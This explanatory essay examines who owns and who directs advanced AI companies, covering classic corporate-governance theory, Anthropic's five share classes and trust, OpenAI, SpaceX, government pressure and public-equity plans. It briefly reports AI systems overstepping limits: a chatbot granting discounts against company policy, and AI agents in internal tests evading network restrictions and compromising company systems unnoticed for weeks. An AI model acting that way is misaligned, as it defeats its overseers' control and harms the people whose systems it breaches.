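# Owning and directing advanced AI: can an AI that belongs to many people be steered toward ends they choose?

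## What it means to own an AI and what it means to direct it

An advanced AI system is property. Its core is a trained model, a very large file of numbers (the weights) that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, a computer program or an action taken online. The company that trained the model normally owns that file. The company belongs to its shareholders, who may be a few founders and investors or, through stock markets and pension funds, millions of people.

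Owning an advanced AI is different from directing it. Ownership means legal title, which usually includes a claim on profits and some right to vote or sell. Direction, or control, means the power to decide what the system is trained to do, whom it serves, and whether anyone changes it or switches it off. The owner of a corner bakery has both ownership and control of the business. In large companies, the two were separated long before anyone built an AI, and lawyers and economists developed most of the vocabulary for describing that separation.

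### Owners who do not run the company

The classic account is *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, a 1932 book by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. It argued that the largest American companies no longer had dominant owners, and that people other than the owners controlled them. The legal scholar Bank credits it with a "profound and enduring influence" on later debates about how to govern public companies.

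In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, Means (1931) split the customary idea of ownership into interests in a business (an expectation of benefit from it) and powers over it. A child who inherits a firm has the interests, while the child's guardian has the powers. Means defined control of a company as the practical ability to select its board of directors. He applied this test to the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies at the end of 1929, and judged that managers with negligible shareholdings controlled 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth. People who owned half or more of the stock controlled only 11% of the companies, which held 6% of the wealth. Means had reasonably firm information for nearly two-thirds of the companies and admitted to "careful guesses" about others, but the gap is too wide to be explained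 by errors in those guesses.

The Pennsylvania Railroad shows how shareholders can own a company without directing it. Its largest shareholder held 0.34% of the stock, and the twenty largest together held 2.7%. A small shareholder could ignore the annual election, attend and cast a vote that counted for almost nothing, or sign the vote over to a committee picked by the existing managers. This let the managers choose their own successors. Spreading the shares more thinly made the managers more secure, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to democratise a company by handing out its stock. Shareholders did sometimes revolt. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of Standard Oil of Indiana, rallied 59% of all votes to remove its chairman, but he needed a costly campaign and the Rockefeller name to do it.

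Other companies separated the two powers on purpose. In 1925, Dodge Brothers issued four-fifths of its common stock without votes, so that the investment bank Dillon Read could control a company worth $130 million with voting shares worth less than $2.25 million, under 2% of the total. Stacking companies has a similar effect. Someone who owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of a third, controls the third with about 13% of its capital (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51). Some companies, including the AI developer Anthropic, still use share classes that separate votes from profits.

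Owners cannot count on managers to do just what the owners would have wanted, and Jensen and Meckling (1976) explained why in *Theory of the Firm*. When one person (the principal) engages another (the agent) and delegates some decisions, the two will probably want somewhat different things. The resulting agency costs have three components: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct, and the loss that remains after both. For example, a landlord pays for inspections, the letting agent buys a bond against theft, and the flat still stands empty for a month because the agent was busy. A sensible landlord accepts some of this loss, since beyond a certain point more inspections cost more than they save.

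Jensen and Meckling also found this problem in cooperatives, mutual companies, universities and government bodies, so it is not unique to capitalism. Transferring an AI developer to the state or to its users would change who the principals are, but the new principals would still have to watch their agents.

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) distinguishes specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. Listing every eventuality is expensive, so someone has to decide the rest, and on their theory ownership is the purchase of these residual rights. Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Hart, Nobel Laureate* (2016) gives the example of a coal mine and a factory. The mine can treat its coal to suit the factory, and its incentive to do so changes if the factory buys the mine. Similarly, when a hospital rents an AI model, the contract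 may set the price and the handling of patient records but leave the developer to decide whether to retrain the model in a way that changes its advice on doses.

This seems to contradict Means, who held that an owner may control nothing at all, because the two theories describe different owners. Means observed in a footnote that Henry Ford legally owned no factories. A corporation owned them, and Ford and his family owned its shares. Likewise, an AI developer holds the residual rights over its model, and a member of the public who owns a share in the developer does not hold those rights directly.

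### From owner to outcome

A shareholder's wish must pass through a chain of people and, near the end, the model itself before it affects what an AI does for a user.

| Link | What it can decide | What holds it to the wishes of others |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Who sits on the board; a few large matters, such as a merger | Company law and the company's charter |
| Board | Who runs the company; its broad strategy and budget | Elections and lawsuits |
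| Executives | Which models to train, at what expense, and when to release them | Pay and the threat of dismissal |
| Specification and training staff | The written rules for the model, its training data, the tests it must pass | Review by managers |
| Model | The words or action in each case, including cases nobody foresaw | Training, testing and monitoring |
| Deploying business | The product's purpose; which tools and data the model can reach | The developer's terms of use |
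| User | What to ask for, and what to do with the result | The product's rules and built-in limits |

In practice, outsiders can also influence the chain of control. Governments regulate companies, and lenders sometimes dictate their policy, as Means noted of banks whose borrowers were deep in debt. Agency costs also arise at every level, as Jensen and Meckling pointed out, because a manager cannot perfectly supervise the people below. Suppose that each of the six handovers in the table passes an instruction on intact nine times in ten, and that failures are independent. The instruction then reaches the end intact about 53 times in 100. The numbers are invented, but they show how a tolerable failure rate at each handover can make the whole chain unreliable.

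The link between the staff and the model needs the most explanation, because nobody writes a modern model's behaviour line by line. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. This gives it both knowledge and habits, so the choice of data already matters. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a much smaller set of examples to shift it toward the behaviour they want. Many also build a reward model, a second model that learns from people's comparisons of paired answers to predict which answer they would prefer. They then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

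A written specification, sometimes called a constitution, describes a good answer for the people and programs that judge the model's answers, and provides a standard for testing. It affects the model through training, so the model may not behave as the document describes. Finally, the business that deploys the model (the operator) places its own instructions before each conversation, such as to answer only questions about train tickets. These instructions change how one product behaves without changing the model's weights. An operator can rewrite them in minutes, whereas repeating pre-training can take months.

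Some of the people who shape a model neither hold shares in the company nor write the model's rules. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, notes that companies outsource much of the human work of refining models to poorer countries. Those workers' judgements are used to train the reward model.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Because power over AI is held at so many points, a promise to "democratise" it may refer to any of them. *Democratising AI*, by Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, identifies four ways AI companies were using the word in 2023. Democratising use means enabling more people to use the systems, through lower prices or simpler interfaces. Democratising development means enabling more people to build or alter them, by lending out computing power or sharing models, up to releasing open-weight models that anyone may download.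 Democratising profits means spreading the money through taxation, philanthropy or binding pledges. Democratising governance means giving more people influence over all these decisions, including the decision to restrict access.

Use of an AI, a share of its profits, the ability to develop it and authority over it can spread separately. A company can give a free chatbot to a billion people without giving any of them a vote on how it behaves. A firm that signed the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge to donate a meaningful part of its profits in any year when they exceed, for example, 1% of world output, would share some of its profits but keep the same board. In 2023 Meta limited the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, but the weights leaked a week later. Far more people could then develop the model, though neither Meta nor any public body had decided that they should.

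Making AI more democratic in one sense can make it less democratic in another. An AI tool for discovering drugs is very useful to a fairly small group of pharmaceutical researchers, but others could use it to find new toxins. If a citizens' assembly voted to restrict access to such a tool, its governance would become more democratic, but its use and development would become less so.

Seger and colleagues conclude that governance comes first, and that wider use, development and profits have value only so far as the people affected want them. This is slightly overstated, because someone who gets medical advice she could not otherwise afford is better off whether or not an assembly approved of it. But they are right that wide access is not evidence of wide control. Rehak argues this more forcefully, saying that companies lease access to users and keep control, and that "democratization" usually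 means access for businesses. He also doubts that anyone could democratise the control of large models, given what they cost to build and maintain, and compares them to nuclear power. That comparison also supports the case for public control, since public regulators decide whether a reactor may run even though few organisations can run one.

### An asset that acts

The theories of the firm share an unstated assumption that the people in charge of an asset determine what it does. If coal goes untreated, somebody at the mine is responsible. But an AI model produces its own response to each situation, including many its makers never considered, so a perfectly governed company may still own a system that does not follow instructions. Neither a shareholder revolt nor a better board would have corrected the Air Canada chatbot, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026)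 cites for giving customers discounts against company policy.

The model is partly like another agent in Jensen and Meckling's sense, since the company delegates decisions to it and must monitor the results. But their remedies assume an agent who responds to pay and can put up money as a guarantee. A model has no salary to lose, so the developer has to rely on training, testing and surveillance.

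Rehak would reject this way of talking. He argues that AI systems have no agency, because their purposes come from outside and their outputs follow from design decisions, random factors or errors, and that calling them agents draws attention away from the organisations responsible. He is right about responsibility, but his picture of language models as machines for recombining text fits badly with AI agents that now work on live software. The dispute also matters less than it seems, because Air Canada had not chosen the discount, whether we call it a decision or a malfunction. Rehak adds that makers simply modify systems that fail to fulfil their purposes, but this assumes that the makers notice the failure and can still repair it.

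Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them, where the outcome is not a foregone conclusion, as the sunrise is. They call whatever sets the goals an entity, and the means it uses a system. A delivery company is an entity, and its trucks and drivers are its system. The drivers are also entities, with goals of their own. The company sets routes and offers bonuses so that the drivers' goals serve its own, rather than steering each truck. On this account, an AI whose behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed is also an entity, whether or not it is conscious, and a company that deploys one is in roughly the same position as the delivery company with its drivers.

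Being in control then requires four things. First, the entity must be able to set and change its goals, so a group that cannot agree on any lacks control even before a machine is involved. Second, it needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Third, it needs enough capacity to meet whatever disturbances arise, which engineers call requisite variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard fails this test, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. An oversight board that meets twice a year to supervise a model holding millions of conversations a day also checks too rarely. Fourth, the goals of the parts must fit those of the whole wherever the two meet. A driver's wish to skip the last three stops conflicts with the goals of the transit service, but a wish to learn the guitar does not affect them.

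These requirements can conflict. A driver with wide discretion copes better with a closed road but has more chances to depart from the company's wishes, and giving an AI agent wide permissions involves the same tradeoff. Control is also relative to a goal, so a group may control what an AI service costs but not what it tells people. And people can lose control without any AI gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court, or when human influence over the economy and the state slowly declines (which some writers call gradual disempowerment).

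The definition is broader than the problem of directing one particular system. Chin and colleagues expressly allow that people might control what they care about without controlling any AI. For a given group and a given AI, their requirements narrow to four conditions. The AI is steerable by the group when all of them hold:

1. The group can decide. It has a procedure that turns its members' differing wishes into an instruction.
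2. The decision binds. The people who train and operate the system have to carry it out, even when they would rather not.
3. The system complies. The model behaves as the instruction intends, in unforeseen cases as well as in rehearsed ones.
4. The group can check and reverse. It can find out what the system did, and can change the instruction, the model or the operators.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. The shareholders of the Pennsylvania Railroad had votes but no practical way to combine them. When the railroad's managers set up the Pennroad Corporation, they put its stock in a voting trust and offered the railroad's stockholders certificates that carried a claim on payouts but no vote, so even a unanimous decision by the buyers would have bound nobody. The trustees of the Interborough Rapid Transit Company held the votes for five years under an agreement that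 could be renewed five times without the investors' consent, so a single choice could stand for thirty years. At Air Canada, the third condition failed because the company's chatbot did not follow its policy.

Whether the four conditions are met also depends on the group. The majority shareholders of an AI developer might meet all of them, while the people who use its model or lose work to it meet none.

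## Finding out who directs an AI company now

Anyone who wants more people to direct an AI first needs to know who directs it now. Auditing the company's decisions one at a time is a better way to find out than reading an organisation chart, because different people hold power over different decisions, and some of them do not work for the company. The most important decisions are whether to release a model, which uses to permit, what to write in the model's specification, whether to sell the company, and whether to shut a model down. For each decision, the auditor asks who can make it, who can block it, and who can only object, for example by complaining, selling shares or cancelling a subscription.

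Evidence of who directs an AI company comes from charters, stock-market filings, large contracts and the law, but private companies publish little of it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to publish much more on 26 October 2026, when it filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. American companies must file one before they first sell shares to the public.

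### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides its common stock into five classes, which separate profits from votes more thoroughly than Dodge Brothers' stock did in 1925.

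| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public buyers, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| F | A company belonging to seven founders (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |
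| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The general vote covers most shareholder decisions, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Because the charter fixes the founders' percentage of the vote rather than their number of votes, issuing more stock cannot dilute their voting power. If Anthropic issues 1,000 new Class A shares, the Class F share gains about 1,004 votes (1,000 × 0.501 ÷ 0.499).

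The founders' economic stake is much smaller than their voting power. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in total. The seven founders together therefore own about 10%. After giving away the four-fifths they have pledged, they would own about 2% but keep their voting majority.

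The offering has gone ahead. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, proposed selling 825 million Class A shares at $70 to $78 each and left the five classes essentially unchanged. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 and raised the number of shares to 980 million. Trading began on 19 November. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy 147 million more, bringing the total to 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion, as Anthropic (2026) reported when the sale closed on 20 November. On the estimate above, the buyers own around 6 or 7% of the company.

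### Why 49.9% of the votes can be worth nothing

Outside shareholders can hold 49.9% of the votes and still have no power, as the Banzhaf index shows. The lawyer John Banzhaf used it in 1965 to criticise local councils with weighted votes, such as the board of Nassau County in New York. Its six members cast 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a motion needed 16. Any two of the three largest members could pass a motion, but one of them with all three of the smallest could not, so the three smallest members' votes could never change a result.

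A holder's index measures how often that holder's vote would change the result, counted across every way the other holders could vote yes or no. With three holders, the other two can vote in four ways.

| Votes held | Needed to pass | Share of divisions in which each holder decides |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 35%, 25% | More than half | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 50.1%, 30%, 19.9% | More than half | 1, 0, 0 |
| 50.1%, 30%, 19.9% | Two-thirds | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 |

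In the top row, any two holders can outvote the third, so the one with 25% has as much power as the one with 40%. In the middle row, the largest holder decides every motion, whatever the others do. Splitting the remaining 49.9% among a million people wouldn't change that. In the filing, Anthropic warned Class A buyers that they generally cannot affect a vote "regardless of how they vote". A two-thirds rule would give the others some power, because the majority holder could no longer pass a motion alone, though it could still block one.

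The seven founders vote within the company that holds the Class F share. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them can decide how the share is voted. A single founder changes the outcome when the other six split three against three, which happens in 20 of their 64 possible divisions, or 31%. That figure probably overstates how often one founder would be decisive, because it treats every division as equally likely, which is unrealistic for colleagues who have worked together for years. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share follows the Class A votes in proportion, so the Class A holders decide. This cannot happen when all seven vote yes or no, but it could if one abstained or left.

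### The trust, and who can overrule it

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they use the single Class T share to choose a majority of its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the arrangement as an attempt to fit corporate governance to the challenges of transformative AI. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the trust was to acquire its power in stages, choosing one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The trustees also received a right to advance notice of certain major board actions.

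Lichtenberg lists four trustees in October 2026: the global health executive Neil Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty. The trustees elect their own successors, without a vote by shareholders or the public.

Anthropic stated in the filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can influence a release only by advising the company or by choosing directors to supervise its executives. Their influence through directors depends on filling the seats. Early in October, the trust had the right to choose four of seven directors but had left one seat vacant (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The trust and the shareholders had therefore each chosen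 three directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the right to break a tie.

An auditor should also ask who can take a power away. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, under terms Anthropic had not published. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could still end it. The author found no such mechanism in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is private.

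The IPO has changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees can do so together. The trustees can therefore now be overruled by people who work at the company they are supposed to watch. He also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, because the Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven remaining. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that the founders may also name confidential, ranked successors. Outsiders therefore cannot know in advance everyone who might inherit a say.

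### Filling in the audit

| Decision at Anthropic | Who can make it | Who can block it | Who can only object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a model | Executives | The board; the US government | Outside shareholders, users |
| Permit or forbid a use | Executives | The board | Outside shareholders, most customers |
| Write the specification | Executives and specialist staff | The board | Outside shareholders, users |
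| Sell the company | The board and the founders' share, acting together | Either of them; competition authorities | Outside shareholders, users |
| Shut a model down | Executives; in some cases the US government | The board, if the executives decided it | Users and businesses that rely on the model |

The founders and the trust depend on each other most in a sale. Delaware law generally requires both the board and a majority of the votes to approve a merger, so neither the founders nor the directors chosen by the trust could complete one alone. The founders have no such formal veto over a model's specification, but two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are the chief executive and the president. In practice, those jobs matter more than the Class F share for most questions about how Claude behaves.

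The largest corporate investors are not in the columns for making or blocking decisions. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range*, reported that Amazon and Google stood to own more than a quarter of the company, but they hold Class N stock, which has no votes. Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and four other companies bought another $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the public offering, at the same price of $83 a share. If one of them sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally turn into Class A stock and gain votes, but only within the 49.9%.

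These companies do have influence as suppliers, which an auditor who read only the share register would miss. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and a company with commitments that large must listen to the firms that provide its chips and data centres.

A public buyer's one legal option besides selling is to sue the directors over their duty to balance profit with the public purpose. Delaware law allows this for stockholders of a listed public benefit corporation who jointly hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,100 Anthropic shares. Courts give directors wide latitude in such cases, and people who use Claude or lose work to it but own no shares have no equivalent right.

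### OpenAI and SpaceX

Since a restructuring in October 2025, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of the public benefit corporation that runs the business of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. At the time of the restructuring, the foundation owned about 26% of the corporation, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Later funding rounds have diluted these stakes, but the foundation's power to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake.

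Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation gets richer when the company does. This gives it money for charitable work and a reason to favour growth. In October 2025 the same people filled nearly all the seats on the foundation's and the company's boards, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained some safeguards, including a foundation safety committee that can halt a release, but these may not be permanent. An expert told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made a stock-market listing difficult, he would not be surprised if the company asked to modify the agreement.

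It is easier to tell who directs SpaceX. In February 2026 it absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and Elon Musk controlled both companies. According to a regulatory filing from before the merger, he held about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes, so every other shareholder's Banzhaf index in a majority vote was zero. Nobody inside the company has the formal power to overrule him, though staff with the right access have altered Grok without permission.

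### When formal control fails

OpenAI's history shows that the legal right to make a decision may not be enough to carry it out. In November 2023, a non-profit board controlled the company, and investors had no right to choose its directors. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had clear authority to do this and gave few details.

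Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and held rights to its technology, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many also had money at stake, since a pending sale of employee shares valued the company at about $86 billion. If the directors had refused to bring Altman back, they might have kept control of a company with few employees left. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

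The directors explained their decision poorly, and a detailed public case might have kept more of the staff. But under the same structure, the staff could still have left and Microsoft could still have employed them. Anthropic's trustees would face a similar problem if their directors tried to dismiss a popular founder. Anthropic's new structure also gives employees a formal part in overruling the trust, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign.

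### Direction without ownership

Governments can direct an AI company without owning any of it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, so a company with customers worldwide may struggle to comply while keeping a service online.

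OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), published in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judged the result to be a licensing system in practice. A company could not easily refuse a request from an agency that had just forced a competitor to withdraw its products. The officials exercising this public power over AI answer to an elected president, but the public could not easily check how they used it. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

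Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. He acted under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

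Anthropic sued, and in late March 2026 a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction against the designation, finding that it was probably unlawful retaliation. Anthropic had to challenge the sanction under the other law separately, in an appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend it while the case continued. While the California case continued, the injunction there protected the company from punishment for setting its own terms of use. It gave no say over those terms to the soldiers who might use Claude or the people they might use it to watch.

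### Who can say no?

An auditor can use share classes and court rulings to identify the institutions that direct an AI company, but not the person who could stop a dangerous training run the same day. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome, with consequences for them if they fail to. The paper distinguishes this from technical control, which is whether anyone can in fact monitor or stop the system. Being able to stop a system is of little use if nobody has the authority to do so.

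They want every developer to publicly answer three questions: who inside the company can refuse, and who is accountable for agreeing; who outside checks the decision, and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. A good answer includes a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a way to stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. They would rather a company admit it has never stopped anything than describe its process.

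These questions suggest three ways to steer an AI company. The first is to record, before each important decision, who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and who is deciding. The second is to give a supervisor authority to stop the work. Most outside evaluators can only look and warn, including those to whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-level access in September 2026. The third is to publish how long a company takes to build a system and how long a proper check takes. If building took six weeks and checking took ten, for example, the company would finish the next model before anyone had finished checking the current one.

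Detection can also be the weak point. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. For weeks, even a person with full authority to stop the agents would not have known to use it.

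Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for publication at first, because a company can do that alone and without slowing down. Contracts that give outsiders the power to call a halt would come next, and then laws. This order is sensible, but they accept that publishing a name transfers no power to anyone. It could also make the named person too cautious, like a surgeon who protects his record by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want reviewers to judge whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence at the time, rather than how it turned out.

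### Should founders and trustees have this much power?

The main argument for founder control is that it protects a company from investors who want quick returns. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that this was one purpose of the extra votes for Anthropic's founders. If a founder delayed a risky release and lost a quarter's revenue, a board that answered to ordinary shareholders might dismiss her. Anthropic also argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked existing shareholders to approve the arrangement before the listing.

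Some evidence suggests that investors do not suffer from such structures. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies listing with more than one class of stock since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of unusually promising companies can demand better terms, so the extra votes may not have caused the higher returns. High returns also don't show whether the founders used their freedom to protect the public.

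The founders' votes also protect them only against pressure from ordinary shareholders. They don't reduce the pressure from competitors or from bills for computing power, so a founder who cannot be outvoted may still feel that she has no choice. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own AI research, and that it would not slow the pace of development alone.

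The trust is the better part of the design, because its members do not profit from rushing and can change a majority of the board. Mowshowitz doubts that they have the right expertise, and describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The more serious problem is that the people Anthropic's mission is meant to benefit cannot choose or remove the trustees, or read the agreement that binds them. The public may do well under this arrangement if the founders and trustees are wise, but it does not direct the company.

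A time limit on founders' control would keep much of the protection while reducing the risk that founders stay in control after their judgement declines. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large American pension funds and other shareholders, has long asked companies with unequal voting rights to end that arrangement within seven years of listing. At Anthropic, the founders' control instead ends with their departures, so it could last for decades.

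## Giving the public shares

Anthropic sold more than a billion shares in November 2026 without giving the buyers the power to win a vote. Besides setting how many shares people get, a plan for wide ownership therefore has to settle who holds them, whether they carry votes, who casts those votes, and whether anyone may sell them.

Each option has a drawback. People who hold shares individually can vote, but they can also sell. In 1992 Russia began giving privatisation vouchers to nearly all its citizens. Many sold theirs cheaply, and by the end of the decade a small group of businessmen controlled many of the largest companies. A public fund can refuse to sell, but its managers cast the votes, so ordinary people depend on them. Founders accept non-voting shares more readily because these don't threaten their control.

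### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the most ambitious current plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would create a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments, and give it half the stock of every large AI company. It would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. These companies would issue new shares to the fund. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so an investor who had owned 10% would own 5%. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from the AI business.

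A seven-person Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes and place as many representatives on each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. The representatives would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and nobody could sue them for putting those goals ahead of profit. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. It could not use them to coordinate how rival companies compete. This might prevent it from making all the companies slow down together, which is the most valuable thing an owner of half of every AI developer could do for safety.

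The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader (for four seats) and the Speaker of the House (for three). The bill limits each party to four seats, but the minority party would draw up none of the lists. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* nonetheless describes the names as bipartisan. The president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This protection may be weak, since in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of other commissions with similar protection while they challenged their dismissals.

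The public is more certain to get the shares than the money. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and pay every American more than $1,000 a year (Newsday, 2026). The payment is consistent with a 5% payout, which would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. But the bill leaves it to Congress to decide how to spend the payout, and says that no payout can require the fund to sell shares. The cash would then have to come from dividends, and Mowshowitz expects none from Anthropic.

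At the offering price, half of Anthropic is worth about $700 billion, so its part of the payout would be $35 billion a year. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. If Anthropic continued at that rate and distributed all of it, the fund's half would be $3.9 billion a year, about a ninth of the $35 billion needed. *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026) reports that when reporters asked Sanders what would happen if the companies made no profit, he replied, "We will see what happens". He added that Americans could not lose money on stock they had not bought. But many Americans already own shares in AI companies through their pensions, and those holdings would be diluted by half. Most people own little stock and would still gain overall.

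The bill had no official cosponsors when Sanders introduced it. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026) reported that he did not expect it to pass and wanted to raise the issue before the midterm elections. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so he or another member would have to reintroduce it.

### Smaller offers

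President Trump has also shown interest in a public stake, saying that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". As of June, the White House had not disclosed how large a stake it wanted or how it would use one. Munis cites a report that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put the shares in Trump Accounts, personal investment accounts for children. A fund would keep the shareholder votes together instead of scattering them across individual accounts.

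The administration's earlier deals suggest how it might use its votes. In August 2025 it converted grants to the chipmaker Intel into a 9.9% stake. Intel described this as passive ownership without a board seat, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) reports that the administration had announced shareholdings in more than two dozen companies by July 2026. Wilkins and Tucker support public equity but object that these deals involved almost no public debate.

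OpenAI's Sam Altman told Sanders that he agreed with the principle of public equity but could not support 50%. He has proposed that every leading American AI developer contribute 5% of its stock to a fund like Alaska's. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* valued OpenAI's contribution at $42.6 billion, or about $125 per American. If the fund paid out 5% a year, each person would get about $6 annually from OpenAI's stake. As of early July, the talks were at an early stage, no other developer had committed, and the plan might have needed an act of Congress.

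The Alaska Permanent Fund invests the state's oil revenue and pays every eligible resident the same dividend. State politicians decide how much to pay, and the dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Residents have no vote on how the fund uses its shares, so a similar fund that owned shares in AI companies would give the public money but no direct say in what those companies do.

Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval, in *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026). The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If each 50% is measured against the original baseline, the board could raise the fund's stake to 13% if the company's value reached three times that baseline. At the offering price, the first 5% is worth about $70 billion, which could go to large donations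 or direct payments to groups such as displaced workers.

The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the public would benefit from these shares without owning them. Delaware law generally bars a company from voting its own stock through a subsidiary, so the fund probably could not vote the shares. Two days later, Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) surveyed the field in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* and wrote that the companies had "begun sketching plans".

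| Plan | Public's stake | Who would hold it | Who would vote | Could the holder sell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 50% of every class of stock | Federal fund | Commission of seven | Payouts may not force a sale |
| Trump administration | Undecided | A federal fund or personal accounts | Undecided | Undecided |
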